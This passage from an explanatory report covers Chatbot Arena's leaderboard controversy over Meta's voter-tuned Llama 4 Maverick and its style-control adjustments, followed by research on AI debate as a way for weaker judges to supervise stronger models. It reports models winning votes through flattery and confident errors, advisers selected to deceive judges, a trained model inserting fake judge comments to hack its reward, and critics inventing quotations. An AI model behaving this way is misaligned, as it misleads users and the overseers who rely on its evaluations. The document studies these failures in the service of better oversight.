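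The released version of Maverick ranked 32nd when Chatbot Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The site also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which Maverick wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version for the top of the ranking, and that the released version had no such tuning.

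The difference in rank exaggerates the difference in appeal, because many models on the site have nearly equal scores. It is also unclear from the public accounts whether the experimental version was among the 27 that Singh and colleagues counted, so the episode is clearer evidence of tuning for voters than of selection among versions.

Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please people. LMArena also promised to change its policy. Under the current rules, a developer who wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This prevents a developer from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but a developer can still tune a model for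 voters and release that same model.

### Style control

The site had already been trying to separate style from substance before Maverick. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group then running the site, describes a method called style control. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry formula, namely an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

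1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)),

where each z measures how far the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ measures how much that feature helps an answer win. The regression estimates the γs and the models' scores together, from the same votes. A model that wins mainly because its answers are long then gets a lower β, since the length term accounts for those wins.

The length difference is (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B), where L_A and L_B are the answers' lengths in tokens. Dividing by the total makes a gap of 20 tokens count for more between short answers than between long ones. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02. LMSYS then puts all the features on a common scale.

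Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, about eight times the next largest (0.031, for lists). If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer beats an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 points on the Arena scale.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
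| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting for formatting alone moved some models further than adjusting for length alone, even though length had a much larger coefficient. Heavily formatted answers also tend to be long, so when the regression leaves length out, the formatting coefficients probably include part of the effect of length.

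Style control lowered the experimental Maverick's rank only from second to fifth. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only part of its advantage over the released version, although the available rankings don't compare the two versions under the same adjustment.

LMSYS warns that the method relies on observed votes rather than an experiment. A longer answer to a reasoning problem may be better because it works through the steps, in which case subtracting the effect of length also removes some real quality. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials, which could show voters the same content at different lengths.

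Automatic benchmarks make similar corrections. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge instead of voters, and its length-controlled version corrects for the difference in length between answers, with a correction that levels off as the difference grows. Using an AI judge is cheaper than collecting votes, but correcting for length leaves the judge's other biases in place, such as the bias toward sycophancy that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

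### Tone, agreement and confident errors

Style control adjusts only for the features it measures. Suppose two models write answers with the same length and formatting, but one endorses users' false beliefs. If that model wins 60% of the votes in the tenth of contests where this happens, and half the votes in the rest, it will win about 51% overall. The regression has no term for agreement, so its estimate of the flattering model's strength will be about 7 points too high. A model that states guesses as facts would gain in the same way if voters found its confidence convincing.

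In a later analysis, Arena counted emojis and had a Gemini model classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. When Arena adjusted for tone and emojis as well as style, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. The adjustment may correct for some flattery, because the "positive" labels include supportive and encouraging language, but it would miss answers that endorse a false belief in a neutral tone.

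Evidence that voters choose incorrect answers is mostly anecdotal. In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a journalist who read the published Maverick contests was baffled that people consistently preferred Maverick's "often incorrect" answers, but didn't report how often this happened. Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide more systematic evidence by measuring Chatbot Arena voters' preference for agreement, but that preference was strongest for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which are questions of judgment rather than fact.

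As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of how often Chatbot Arena voters prefer factually wrong answers. Researchers could estimate this from the votes the site has released. They would take factual prompts, check both models' answers against outside sources, and count how often a wrong answer beat a right one. Comparing pairs of similar length would show how much of the problem remains after style control.

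### Rules and adjustments in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many private versions each developer could test at once, for example to three, but it did neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several versions before release and to withdraw them, and Arena gives developers the results privately.

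Since September 2025, Chatbot Arena has instead marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after release. This mainly reduces the effect of luck on the score. If Arena combines old and new votes, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would halve the part of the score that came from luck, but the part that comes from pleasing voters would remain.

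Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records other corrections. The site limits repeated prompts and discards votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to, so it added a term for each bias to the regression, as style control does for length. Arena doesn't apply style control by default to its ranking of search tools because it found that style affects votes differently there.

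A newer service, AutoEvals, ranks models using reward models trained on millions of Arena votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. This makes it much easier to test many versions, since nobody has to wait for votes. It also adds the reward models' prediction errors to any mistakes the voters make.

Arena has also begun to measure some kinds of dishonesty directly. Its BullshitBench asks questions based on nonsensical premises and records whether a model objects. Arena tested more than 80 models, which clearly objected between 2% and 91% of the time. In October 2026 it added an Alignment Index, which tracks how often AI agents take unauthorized actions, make false attributions or deceptively report that they have finished a task. A developer choosing among private versions could use both measures to rule out a version that wins votes but accepts nonsensical premises or misreports its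 work.

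## Debates in which more persuasive AI made judges more accurate

Voters on Chatbot Arena compare answers from two models that never see each other's work. In a debate, by contrast, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that judges became more accurate when the debaters argued more persuasively.

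### A story that the judge could not read

Khan and colleagues used difficult questions about science-fiction stories and paired each question's right answer with the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, after seeing each other's arguments from earlier rounds. A program compared their quotations with the story and marked exact matches as verified. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations, so judges could recognize invented ones, unlike the reward model in Wen and colleagues' story experiment.

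For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions, a setup the papers call "consultancy". The researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time and allowed it 300 words per round so that judges in both settings read about the same amount.

### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

In best-of-n, a debater wrote n arguments, and GPT-4-Turbo, which could not read the story either, picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. According to Arcadia Alignment, a research group that later built on this work, a placeholder replaced the opponent's argument during this selection. Khan and colleagues also tried critique and refinement, in which another model criticized a draft, GPT-4-Turbo chose the most helpful criticisms, and the debater revised its argument. Best-of-n produced more persuasive arguments, but the gains levelled off after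 16 drafts.

| Help for the judge | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% right | 48% right |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The debaters and advisers in these tests were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge and could read the story, it was right 92.5% of the time.

To see how persuasiveness affected accuracy, the researchers held a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and criticism. They rated the debaters by their wins, as in chess. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge was right more often when the debaters had higher ratings.

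Judge accuracy rose with debater persuasiveness, but this trend partly reflects better models rather than harder selection, because the choice of language model affected persuasiveness most. The trend also appeared when the researchers looked only at best-of-n versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. In the main test, human judges saw only the strongest debaters, so the evidence for the trend comes from model judges.

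### Why the true side gained more

Selection in these debates changed how well each side argued, but not which answer it defended. One side always wins, so if selection makes both sides more convincing by the same amount, the gains cancel out. Judges become more accurate only if selection helps the side defending the true answer more than it helps the other side.

Quotations seem to be one reason more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. The stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and longer ones. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they removed the arguments and left only the quotations, accuracy was higher than with both, so the debaters' own prose helped the false side on balance.

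The models' earlier training may also help explain the true side's advantage. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) likewise found that models argue better for positions they already hold, although it tested subjective questions. The true side's advantage might be smaller if the models were willing to deceive.

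With a single adviser, selection instead lowered the judge's accuracy, and it helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so selection had more room to improve their deception.

A simpler explanation is that judges already accepted correct answers from advisers at close to the maximum rate. Suppose a judge accepts an adviser's answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the strength of the argument. Before selection, arguments for the truth have a mean strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while arguments for the falsehood have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7, so selection strengthens the true side more. If a debate judge applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the same average strengths, the results are as follows.

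| Drafts (n) | Judge accepts a right adviser | Judge accepts a wrong adviser | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy in a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 55.4% | 62.2% |
| 16 | 94% | 85% | 54.5% | 73.7% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 94% | 52.2% | 81.3% |

The same arguments make the judge less accurate when they come from a single adviser and more accurate when they are part of a debate. A single adviser can succeed by making the judge more willing to believe anything, but a debater who does this also helps the opponent they have to beat.

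Some of the decline in Khan and colleagues' experiment probably came from an unusually trusting judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that the judge agreed with the strongest advisers more than 90% of the time. The adviser was wrong half the time, so a judge that always agreed would be right only half the time.

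### Training models to debate

In their main experiments, Khan and colleagues selected arguments without training the debaters. Anthropic reported in a 2023 progress update that training and best-of-n both made debaters more convincing, but that stronger debaters did not clearly make judges more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues got a better result a year later with similar questions. They first trained the judge to be less trusting, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to win debates against itself. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training advisers that argued alone made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

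The debater and the adviser also learned different habits. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story and the adviser about 70% fewer, though the adviser's decline was barely significant. In the adviser's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its first. A different judge, GPT-4o, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge had (a correlation of 0.98). It agreed much less about the advisers (0.51), which suggests that they had learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

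Arnesen and colleagues also tested which part of a debate helps.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68% |
| Advisers for both answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Advisers for both answers, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gain came from hearing a case for each answer, and little from the debaters' replies to each other. Judges were just as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply. This fits poorly with the original theory of debate, which relied on opponents exposing each other's errors. It also suggests a simpler remedy than a full debate, which is to show raters the best case for a competing answer.

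### People with strong beliefs

Story questions rarely involve a judge's existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge whether specific claims were true. GPT-4o argued one side or both, using reference sources.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with a single adviser. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with model judges.

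The size of debate's advantage depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people were right about 84% of the time after hearing an adviser who argued for the truth, and 37% after hearing one who argued for the falsehood. An adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave people more accurate than debate did, if they trusted it to the same degree. Many chatbots are right more often than that on ordinary factual questions, so debate is most useful where a model is often wrong or has an incentive to mislead.

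In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without the hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life, before non-expert human judges. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve with a single adviser. However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and the percentages fit a group of 92 people, in which 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a decline of borderline significance.

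Judges also respond to style in a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories in which one side sometimes used jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early framing of the case. These techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only versions that swayed at least one model judge, so the techniques may be weaker in ordinary debates. If both sides used them equally well, the effects would largely cancel out, but debate protects judges less when one side is better at them.

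### Adding a critic to open-ended answers

In most of these experiments, researchers supplied two answers, one of which was always right. A chatbot has to write its own answer, and all its drafts may be wrong. Newer studies therefore have one model propose an answer and another criticize it before the judge decides.

Arcadia Alignment's 2026 experiments are the closest to ordinary best-of-n. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote answers to 28 programming, puzzle and formal mathematics questions, and a weaker model judged them. On the programming questions, choosing the answer the judge rated highest raised the judge's ratings but lowered accuracy. When the judge also read a criticism of each answer, selection raised accuracy instead. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Choosing the most damaging criticism rather than an ordinary one made almost no difference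 overall. On the mathematics questions, letting the model reason for longer worked better than debate. The sample is very small.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using approval from a weaker model. Without a critic, approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, eventually in almost every answer. With a critic that earned more when the judge rejected the answer, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training on an answer key reached 77.3%. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the modest gain in peak accuracy when a developer has no answer key to show when to stop training.

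The judge stayed the same throughout that training. Developers can correct for a bias towards length or agreement with a penalty only after they identify it, but a critic can point out an error that nobody anticipated. Showing the judge two solutions did not protect it from being exploited when neither came with an argument against the other. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose the better of two solutions, as raters usually do, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time.

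Critics help judges only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. For a fairer comparison, the single adviser used without a critic defended its own answer rather than an assigned one. In three pairings, adding a critic made judges 7–10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. It had no effect in the other two, where the critics were no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judges tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it.

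Training can also teach a critic to mislead. In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, critics won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited them to 50 to 150 words. The limit worked, but it can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics routinely invented quotations from the answers they were attacking, and the judge often believed them. An automatic quotation check like Khan and colleagues' would catch invented quotations, but not false claims about the mathematics.
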